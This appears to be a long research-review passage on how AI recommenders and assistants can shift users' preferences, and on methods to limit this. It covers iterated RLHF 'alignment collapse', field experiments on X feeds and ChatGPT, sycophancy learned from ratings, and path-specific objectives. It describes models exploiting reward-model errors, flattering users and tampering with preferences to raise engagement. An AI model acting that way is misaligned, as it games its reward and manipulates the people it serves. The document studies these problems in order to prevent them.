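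### Retraining language models on feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can also run in rounds, with people judging the latest model's answers each time. Two recent papers examine this loop and reach rather different conclusions.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model. A much larger reward model stood in for the human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. Overoptimisation, in which the language model scores well on the small reward model but not on the large one, tended to decrease from round to round. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample.

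Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how the same loop can go wrong. Let ψ be the language model's parameters, and let φ*(ψ) be the reward model that developers would get by training on its answers. If J is the language model's objective, the full effect of a change in ψ is

dJ/dψ = ∂J/∂ψ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dψ).

The first term covers better scores from the current reward model. The second covers the effect of the language model's answers on the next reward model, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering. Standard training omits the second term, much as some of the algorithms Krueger and colleagues tested hide an incentive from the learner. The language model then exploits the reward model's errors by giving answers it overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the errors. Gauthier and colleagues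 call this alignment collapse.

Their remedy restores an approximation of the missing term. It lowers the score of answers that the reward model overrates, because honest judgements of those answers would lower their future scores. They tested it on a language model with a billion parameters over 500 iterations. Another model then compared the answers with those from standard training on 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, a version that consulted the simulated human judge when choosing answers beat standard training in 63% of comparisons. A more practical version, which did not consult the judge at that stage, won 55%.

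Differences in the reward models and how they were trained may help explain the apparent conflict between the two papers. In Gauthier and colleagues' smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. In their language-model test, they retrained only the reward model's final layer. Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model from the same starting point in every round, and their best method kept all the old data.

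In both papers, the judge is a model whose preferences never change. With a fixed judge, looking ahead discourages the language model from exploiting errors, because later judgements will correct them. If the language model's answers could change the judge, the full effect of a change in ψ would also include the higher scores it could earn from a judge it had persuaded. If the proposed remedy also accounted for this effect, it might reward persuasion. Gauthier and colleagues did not study this case.

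### When preferences change with the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, do let the users change. In their model, a generator produces several candidates, and a user picks one, favouring those that match θₜ. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Developers train the next generator on the chosen outputs, sometimes mixed with real reference data. The users' preferences then move towards the average features m of what the new generator produces:

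θₜ₊₁ = (1 − b)θₜ + b·mₜ₊₁,

where b is between 0 and 1.

If developers train only on chosen outputs and an item has a large enough initial advantage, the generator ends up producing only that item, and the users' preferences come to match it. If reference data make up a large enough share of the training data, there is only one equilibrium, and the generator and the users reach it from any starting point.

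Wei and colleagues present this as a way to preserve variety and avoid lock-in. But "any starting point" includes the users' initial preferences. In this equilibrium, what people end up wanting depends on the reference data and that data's share of the training, both of which the platform chooses. Two populations with opposite tastes would end up with the same ones, whereas lock-in would preserve some trace of what each wanted first.

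Their main experiment used an image generator and ten categories, such as airplanes and cats. When the simulated users started with a preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes in its outputs rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users preferred cats, the outputs shifted towards cats. When 90% of the training data were real images spread evenly over the categories, the outputs stayed close to even in both cases.

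These runs show more about the generator than about changing preferences. The users wanted only airplanes from the beginning, so the generator moved towards them. The experiment also used b = 0.01, so after 20 rounds the initial preferences still had a weight of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Wei and colleagues report that other values of b mainly changed how fast preferences drifted and that lock-in occurred anyway, so repeated selection seems to have caused most of the lock-in.

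The runs also do not confirm the theorem about a single equilibrium. At the selection strength used in the experiment, the proof requires generated images to make up less than a billionth of the training data, but the stable runs used 10%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the proven limit is a worst case and that larger shares can work in practice. Still, the outputs in the two runs became similar before the users' preferences had much time to do so.

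### Changes in the data and changes in people

All of these loops can make the same log look different from one round to the next. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review the ways in which this happens. They separate shifts that a model causes from those with an outside cause, such as an ageing population, and distinguish several kinds of feedback loop. Suppose a music service finds that jazz makes up a growing share of what its listeners play. The cause could be any of the following:

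| What happened | Kind of change | Did anyone's taste in music change? |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners who dislike jazz left the service | Sampling loop | No |
| The service recommended little else, so it collected few data on other music | Model loop | No |
| The service moved jazz to the top of the page | Outcome loop | Not necessarily |
| Listeners played jazz on purpose to influence later recommendations | Adversarial loop | No |
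| A popular film made people curious about jazz | Outside cause | Yes, a natural preference shift |
| Repeated recommendations gave people a taste for jazz | Individual loop | Yes, an induced preference shift |

Statisticians often divide such shifts differently, into covariate shifts, where the features of the data change but their relationship to the outcome stays the same, and concept shifts, where that relationship changes. A concept shift does not necessarily mean that people have changed. If the service moves jazz to the top of the page, listeners with the same history become more likely to play it, which is a concept shift without any change of taste. A change of taste can also appear as a covariate shift. Suppose the service uses recent plays to predict the next one. A listener who has come to love jazz will have more jazz in her recent plays, and these may predict her next choice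 as well as they did before.

An experiment could help separate these cases. The service could give two randomly chosen groups different recommendations for some months and track everyone, including those who leave. It could then offer both groups the same music in the same order and compare what they choose.

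## What experiments on users have measured

Researchers have run experiments much like the one just described, but with news feeds and chatbots instead of music. To show that a system changed what people want, an experiment has to rule out that they only express the same wants differently. It also needs a comparison group, because some people's preferences would have changed without the system. To show user tampering, researchers also need evidence that the system chose its outputs because changing the person increases its reward.

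### The same preferences, expressed differently

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer preference questions without changing their reward functions. Participants compared pairs of short vehicle routes on a map. A route loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. People can judge a route by the points it collects (its partial return) or by how far it falls short of the best possible driving (its regret).

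Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. It can take a detour, spending three moves collecting the only two coins and ending up eight moves from the goal, or it can drive three moves straight towards the goal. The detour has the higher partial return, −1 against −3. But the vehicle can then finish with at most 41 points, compared with 45 if it drives straight, so the detour has a regret of 4 and the direct route has none. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, two people with the same reward function can have very different preferences: someone who judges by partial return prefers the detour 88% of the time, and someone who judges by regret prefers it about 2% of the time.

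Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people's answers close to either standard by showing them the relevant totals or by training them to apply it. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant only in some settings. The training did not always carry over to a new task.

In these experiments, the rules of the game fixed the rewards, so a change in participants' answers could count as a change in how they expressed their preferences. No such rules fix what people want from politics or friendships, so studies of real feeds and chatbots cannot separate changed preferences from changed expression as cleanly. Clicks are also an imperfect expression of preferences. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes research that collected Twitter's engagement-based and chronological feeds for the same users at the same time. The engagement-based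 feed contained more emotional posts and more posts hostile to other groups, although users did not necessarily say they preferred those posts.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, built an experiment around this choice. They paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The experiment therefore tests the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as those of switching it off:

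| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expresses anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

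Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. That would take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had an effect of only 0.02 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though this part of the experiment had three times as many participants. The effect of switching it on seems to come from Republicans and Independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed.

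Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-sided result to the accounts people follow. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and switching it off does not undo those follows. Even on a chronological feed, people who had tried the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not. An algorithm's influence can therefore last without a lasting change in θ, because the person may keep seeing persuasive posts and might drift back if those posts stopped.

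The table fits this explanation. After seven weeks, the people who switched the algorithm on answered much like those who had been using it all along. But users had originally chosen their own feeds, and those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, although an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

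In earlier experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains that such an experiment could miss an algorithm's influence because users on chronological feeds are a poor baseline. Their feeds still contain posts that other people reshared after an algorithm recommended them, and past recommendations may have shaped whom they follow.

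These experiments also measure political attitudes, whereas the theory is about preferences. Ranking inflation above other issues is fairly close to stating a preference, but calling an investigation unacceptable depends partly on beliefs about the facts, and people who saw different posts may have seen different claims. The broad notion of θ covers both answers. However, neither shows whether people came to want more posts of the same kind, which is the change that would most directly benefit the feed.

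### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Researchers can also design feeds to test what a feed can change. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five new ranking algorithms or to a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. One algorithm ranked compassionate or thoughtful posts higher and insults and moral outrage lower. Another added posts from 95 news organisations with varied political leanings.

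Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the shift in attitudes on X. The index includes a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the ratings shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which has averaged about 0.6 points a year.

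The main result passed the usual 5% significance threshold, but it was one of ten planned outcomes. If the ten were independent and none had really changed, at least one would still pass it about 40% of the time. Other evidence makes a chance result less likely. All five algorithms had estimated effects in the same direction, and two of those effects, 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, were individually significant. In two similar experiments that Stray and colleagues cite, the reductions were 2.1 points after ten days of reranking on X and 0.96 points after people subscribed to news from the other side.

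The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. People in the treated groups reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The true effect of such rankings may be larger than measured, because the extension could not change what people saw on their phones. The experiment also could not measure what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once and people began to write different posts.

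Still, these changes are small for six months of deliberate effort. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, ten posts were enough to make a partisan user much more likely to click on their own side's posts. Clicks and warmth towards a party are different measures, but the field experiments give no evidence that real users change nearly as quickly.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Using an assistant can change whom people want to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. Other results from the trial had appeared in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice.

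Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues. A separate question asked whether they would choose a human, so they could say yes to both:

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
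| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group makes this a stronger test than a before-and-after comparison. Its members also used ChatGPT every day for a month, so greater familiarity with the product cannot by itself explain why only the other groups moved towards AI. But even in the personal group, nearly three-quarters of people would still choose a human at the end.

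The trial's main weaknesses are that it relies on what people say they would do and that its analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others missed surveys or daily conversations. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group were willing to choose AI, compared to 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, chance alone would rarely produce so wide a gap, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

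Shi and colleagues adjusted for these initial preferences and still found a clear difference. The initial gap alone is also unlikely to explain the increase, because a group that starts unusually high by chance tends to fall back towards the average, whereas the personal group rose further.

It is less clear whether the conversations gave people a new preference or taught them something about AI, a difficulty that Russell's durian example also raises. Two shorter experiments by the same researchers provide some evidence on this. Participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected.

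Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared to 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that talking to an AI shifts people towards AI. But judging by the numbers of participants in each group, most of the difference seems to have come from the human conversations. Among people assigned to an AI, the share who wanted one rose by only about two points, from about 68%. Among those assigned to a human, it fell by about 17 points, from about 62%. The comparison is rough, because the first question was about a particular experience and the second about a future one.

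In the month-long trial, people were also more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings, even after adjusting for their initial preference and assigned topic. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with nearly double the odds. The trial did not randomise validation, so people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have prompted more of it. If validation does cause the shift, an assistant rewarded for each returning user would have an incentive to provide more of it.

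### Repeated use and personalisation

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, tested whether an assistant influences people more when it knows more about them. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier sessions, another group's had a profile based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand, and the third group's had neither.

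People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time. Their ratings of closeness averaged 4.2 and rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 points from the first session to the fifth. They also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. Neither form of personalisation significantly affected any of these trends, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure. However, the study had no group that did not talk to a chatbot, so it cannot separate the effects of the conversations from those of answering the same questions five days in a row.

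After the first session, both personalised groups said they were less likely than the third group to act on the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember yet, so this difference may come from its instructions to personalise. By the end of the study, the difference had narrowed.

People in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but people in the survey group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large file of personal data seems more like a machine, which makes it harder to use as a substitute for a friend. They did not test this explanation directly, but the result counts against the idea that more personal data always means more influence.

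After five days, participants were also more willing to accept that people seek friendship from chatbots or share intimate information with them. Meta-preferences might shift with use in the same way, although this result also lacks a comparison with people who did not use a chatbot.

### Sycophantic answers

Williams and colleagues showed that training on simulated users' ratings can teach an assistant to please people at their expense. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) instead used ratings that 1,500 people from 75 countries had given to language models' answers in 2023. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these ratings in two ways. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a representation of each person. In a blind test two years after the original ratings, 530 of the participants compared both versions with the untuned model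 and with one given a written description of the participant.

Users preferred the fine-tuned models to the untuned one. On a 100-point scale, the individually tuned version scored 5.8 points higher than the untuned model, and the version trained on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points higher. Another language model graded the fine-tuned models as more sycophantic, by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.6 points. The fine-tuned models also gave longer and more specific answers.

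Sycophancy accounts for only part of the fine-tuned models' appeal. Among answers of similar length, each additional point of sycophancy went with a preference rating 2.25 points higher, and each additional point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. Multiplying these figures by how much fine-tuning changed each trait gives about 1.1 rating points for sycophancy and 2.2 for specificity. This rough estimate from correlations suggests that most of what the models learned was useful, but that they also learned some flattery, because people reward both.

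These ratings show that flattery pleases people, and Akbulut and colleagues summarise two experiments suggesting that it can also change them. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to behave considerately in conflicts, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that longer exposure could affect people's satisfaction with their social lives. In another experiment that Akbulut and colleagues cite, however, participants seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

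These results support the concern about sycophancy with evidence from real people as well as simulations. Training on real ratings made a model more sycophantic, and in separate experiments sycophantic advice changed what people intended to do. To show that such a change benefits the system, a study would also have to find that the changed users later give higher ratings than their enjoyment of each flattering answer would explain.

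### How stable people's preferences are

Kirk and colleagues also found that participants' preferences were fairly stable. In 2023, participants wrote a short statement of how they wanted AI models to behave. When shown their statement two years later, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

But asking people whether they still agree with their own words is a weak test, since many like to appear consistent. When given the chance to edit their statements, 46.8% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, about one sentence, in statements that were originally two to five sentences long. Only about a third of the original participants returned, and those who did may have been unusually content with AI. The statements also concern how an assistant should behave,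 and someone could hold the same view on that for two years while conversations with assistants changed what they wanted from their friends.

More specific preferences seem to change more often. In a study for *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, activities and daily routines, in seven surveys over 13 weeks. They also described new experiences they were planning and, for each one, listed six preferences it might affect. Of these experiences, 470 took place and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of those, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

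This is one of the few measurements of how real people's preferences change around events in their lives, and studies of induced shifts need such a baseline. However, it is a raw count, so it would include large shifts unrelated to the event. Participants may also have used AI or social media during those weeks, so the shifts may not all be natural. The finding is compatible with the stability that Kirk and colleagues found, because a person's general wish for honest answers can persist through many changes in what they want to eat or do at the weekend.

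### Assistants that serve outdated preferences

Li and colleagues used these ratings to calibrate a test of whether language models detect that a user's preferences have changed. The users in the test are simulated, because real conversations do not record when or why a preference changed. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice, but does not say so. Later, she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which would have suited her before.

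The full test has 4,245 questions, each preceded by about six months of conversation. The best of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. Scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without seeing the history.

The outdated reply made up 29.2% of the models' errors on average, and more than 25% for every model. If errors were spread evenly, it would have made up 25%. All 25 models also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. These differences are consistent but modest, and the models often failed even when the preferences had not changed.

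Better memory would not necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the whole history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. The models could use the new preference when the user stated it, but they often failed to infer it from the event.

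Li and colleagues asked three people to infer a user's new preference from the old one and the conversation about the event. The majority agreed with the intended answer in 86.7% of 60 cases, so such inferences are usually reasonable, but not always. A new chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. If her assistant assumed otherwise and gave her only direct advice, she might get used to it, and the guess would become true partly because the assistant had acted on it.

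### Whether the influence pays

No study described here shows a deployed system influencing users because doing so helps it meet its objective. The experiment on X comes closest among the studies of feeds, because switching on the algorithm increased engagement and changed attitudes. But posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. An algorithm that selected posts only for their immediate appeal could have chosen the same ones, with any change in users' politics as a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which need not be related to engagement.

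In the browser experiment by Stray and colleagues, their ranking algorithms reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, as one would expect if those platforms' own rankings were good at keeping people online. But time on X increased by 0.32 minutes a day, so X's own ranking was not the best available for desktop viewing time. The theorem about long horizons may therefore not describe X, which may be using a worse policy or pursuing a different objective.

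Researchers could extend the experiment on X to test whether shifting users' attitudes increases their engagement. After seven weeks, they could show both groups the same posts and see whether the people whose attitudes had shifted now engaged with them more. A positive result would mean that the shift increased engagement, but the algorithm might still have caused the shift by accident. To establish tampering, researchers would also have to compare the algorithm, as Evans and Kasirzadeh do, with a recommender trained where recommendations cannot change preferences. This would require access to a platform's training process and a model of how its users change that is accurate enough to remove the effect, so an outside team with a browser extension could not do it.

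## Methods for limiting induced preference shifts

Unlike outside researchers, platforms have records of what they showed each user and what the user chose. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose using these records to estimate, before a platform releases a new recommender, how it would change users' preferences. Developers would fit a model of how preferences change, simulate users of the new recommender and measure how far the simulated preferences move from a baseline. They could then reject the recommender or retrain it with a penalty for that distance.

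### Predicting how a recommender will change people

At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the user's preferences θₜ and the chosen item xₜ are vectors, and their dot product θₜ·xₜ measures how much the user values the item. Carroll and colleagues call θₜ·xₜ "engagement".

The platform can see slates and choices but not θₜ. It therefore needs a choice model, which gives the probability that someone with particular preferences picks each item. Carroll and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists, so that the probability of picking item x from a slate is proportional to

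e^(β θₜ·x).

The larger β is, the more consistently people pick the items they value most.

They then train a neural network on the platform's past data. From the slates and choices up to step t, the network estimates how likely each possible θₜ₊₁ is. The choice model turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network to make users' actual choices as probable as possible. If many listeners start picking folk from mixed slates after a week of mostly folk recommendations, the network learns that such weeks tend to make people like folk more.

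To simulate a new recommender, developers start with a user's record. The recommender picks the next slate, the network predicts the user's choice, and the developers add both to the record and repeat. They then average many simulated futures to forecast the user's preferences.

This forecast starts with users whose preferences the old recommender may already have changed. If it has pushed them to an extreme, a new recommender that keeps them there will seem to cause no shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore train additional networks to estimate users' initial preferences from their later choices and to simulate how the new recommender would have affected those users from the beginning. In their tests, these simulations were somewhat less accurate than ordinary forecasts.

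### Measuring the distance from safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define which changes are bad. They choose a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and treat any large departure from them as a warning. They measure the distance as

D = Σ E[θₜ·xₜ − θₜ^safe·xₜ].

Here θₜ is the person's preference state under the new recommender, xₜ is the item they pick, and θₜ^safe is what their preference state would have been under a safe shift. Suppose a listener picks ten jazz albums. Each is worth 0.9 to her under the preferences she developed on the service but would have been worth 0.3 under her baseline preferences, so the distance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 6.

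One baseline keeps the person's initial preferences, θ₀, at every step. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, because people's preferences also change without a recommender. Their other baseline is the natural preference shift, which is ideally how someone's preferences would develop if they could take in all the available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a random recommender, which still shows people a feed but picks its content at random.

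The distance also does not reflect some changes, because it depends only on the items people pick. If a service shows only jazz, and a listener loses her interest in folk while liking jazz as much as before, the distance is zero. It can be negative if the items would have suited her baseline preferences better than her present ones.

To turn the distance into a penalty, let U be the total value of the chosen items by the person's present preferences, U₀ their value by the initial preferences, and U_nat their value by the natural ones. Subtracting both distances, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

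U − ν₁(U − U₀) − ν₂(U − U_nat) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)U + ν₁U₀ + ν₂U_nat.

If both weights are 1/3, as in the experiments, all three values count equally, so the penalised recommender has to satisfy three versions of the same person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a way to hedge against uncertainty about what a change in preferences is worth.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe the true preferences of real ones. The simulated preferences were points on a circle and started near 130°. Users chose more consistently if their preferences were near 80°, and even more consistently near 270°. Consistent users bring more engagement, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting preferences to 270°. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's claim that predictable users are more profitable.

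Following an economic theory of chosen preferences, users tended to adopt preferences they expected future slates to satisfy, but gave much more weight to their existing ones. With a random recommender, most users drifted towards 80°, while the long-horizon recommender drove them to 270°.

The table shows the total value of the items that users picked under four recommenders:

| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
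|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The 35% gap mentioned earlier between the long-horizon and myopic recommenders is a difference in this sum. The myopic recommender in turn did 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon recommender. But Carroll and colleagues had trained the penalised recommender to maximise this sum, so its high total mainly shows that the training worked.

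Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender led people to pick items they would have slightly disliked under their natural preferences. Its distance from natural shifts was 8.58 (7.49 + 1.09), which the penalty reduced to 0.71.

The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it might matter to a platform that depends on advertising. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the myopic recommender. Some of the lost engagement was also enjoyment that people would have had only because the recommender had changed their preferences.

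These figures come from tests in which the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and Carroll and colleagues knew exactly how those users would change. A real platform would have to rely on the neural network for both training and evaluation. A penalised recommender that trained only on users simulated by the network did almost as well, with a true sum of 15.52. When evaluated with the network, every penalised long-horizon recommender also scored higher than every unpenalised one.

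However, it greatly underestimated the harm. For the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table, it estimated the distance from natural shifts at 3.53, less than half the true 8.58. Such a network could help developers choose between recommenders, but they couldn't rely on it to show that a recommender stays within a fixed limit.

Carroll and colleagues also gave the network a wrong choice model, with incorrect values of β for people with different preferences. The network's estimates of users' preferences stayed close to the best possible ones, although larger errors in β made the estimates worse. Errors in β also made the network worse at predicting choices. Since a platform can observe choices, developers could use poor predictions to detect a bad choice model.

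Good predictions do not prove that the choice model is right, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. The test also varied only how consistently people choose. Real people may follow a different rule, like the participants in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments who judged a route by its regret instead of its points.

### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt try to remove a system's incentive to change people instead of penalising the changes. They call part of the system's environment delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are delicate because it may be unethical for a company to rank them from best to worst, and a system with an incentive to change them could do harm. They call the rest of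 the environment robust, and the system may influence it freely.

If θ is the delicate part, an ordinary system chooses the action a that maximises

E[U(a, θ(a))],

where θ(a) is how the person's preferences develop after a. A system with a path-specific objective maximises

E[U(a, θ(ā))],

where ā is a default action. It counts the other effects of a, but calculates the reward as if the person's preferences had developed as they would after ā. In a causal influence diagram, this removes every path from the decision to the reward that passes through θ.

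In the earlier example, an ordinary recommender shows a user a political post because it makes her angry, and anger raises the probability that she clicks on it from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose the default is an apolitical post, which leaves her calm. The path-specific recommender then scores the political post at 0.3 and shows her the apolitical one, which scores 0.4.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate θ(ā):

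- simulate how preferences would develop under a trustworthy default policy, which they consider the most principled method
- assume a simple rule for how preferences develop naturally
- hold preferences fixed, for instance at their initial values, if they are unlikely to change much

Counterfactual reward learning and context swapping can both be seen as ways of setting a baseline estimate of a person's preferences. Whichever method developers use, the estimate must not depend on the action the system is considering, or the system will again have an incentive to shift those preferences.

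### Barging someone off a path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the task ends | Reward of 1, and the task ends |
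| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the task ends |
| Barge into the person | The person falls into the river, with no reward | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It therefore sees no gain from pushing the person, so it takes the long path and gets a reward of 1.

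If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It occasionally barged into the person by accident and then used the short path, so its average reward was 1.43. The objective therefore doesn't require an agent to preserve the delicate state or ignore changes in it. A recommender with this objective could adapt to a user's new taste, even one it caused by accident.

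### Removing the incentive does not remove the influence

Farquhar and colleagues then used Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. In it, people become more interested in whatever they see, and an outer loop copies the most successful recommenders. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the site as robust, because they thought a site may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change people's interests. The outer loop ranked the recommenders by how they would have scored if users' interests had followed the baseline.

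All three baselines made users' interests change more slowly, and simulating a random default policy worked slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, users' loyalty changed as quickly as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced the change in interests at first but increased it by the end, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

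Users' interests still changed under every method. Even a random recommender changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing users the same topics more often. A path-specific objective does not prevent this, because the recommender still earns reward for articles users already like.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to be harmed by side effects. They compare a stable but delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being dropped or used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions.

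Proving stability is an open problem, though a single counterexample would disprove it. In the experiment on X, switching on the algorithm shifted some people's political attitudes. If that shift was a side effect of showing engaging posts, a path-specific objective might have done little to prevent it.

Shortening the agent's horizon also removes the incentive to shift preferences, but less selectively. *MONA* (2025) proves that an agent trained on immediate reward and an overseer's approval has no control incentive over later states. A recommender trained this way would also have no incentive to earn a user's loyalty, unless the overseer approved of doing so.

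### What each method requires

Both methods need a baseline that nobody observes, but they differ in what else developers have to know:

| | Penalising estimated shifts | Path-specific objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | A choice model, and a network that learns from data how preferences change | A causal diagram that separates preferences from everything else |
| Baseline | Initial preferences and a random recommender | A default policy, an assumed rule or fixed preferences |
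| Data | Slates and choices from varied recommenders | At least partial measurements of the delicate state |
| Treatment of side effects | Penalises them if they raise the value of the chosen items above the baseline | Ignores them |
| Incentive that remains | To keep preferences near the baseline | None to control preferences, if the diagram and baseline are right |

The penalised and path-specific objectives can be very similar. If ν₁ = 0 and ν₂ = 1, the penalised objective is just U_nat, which values everything by the preferences people would have had with a random recommender. A path-specific objective with a random default policy does much the same.

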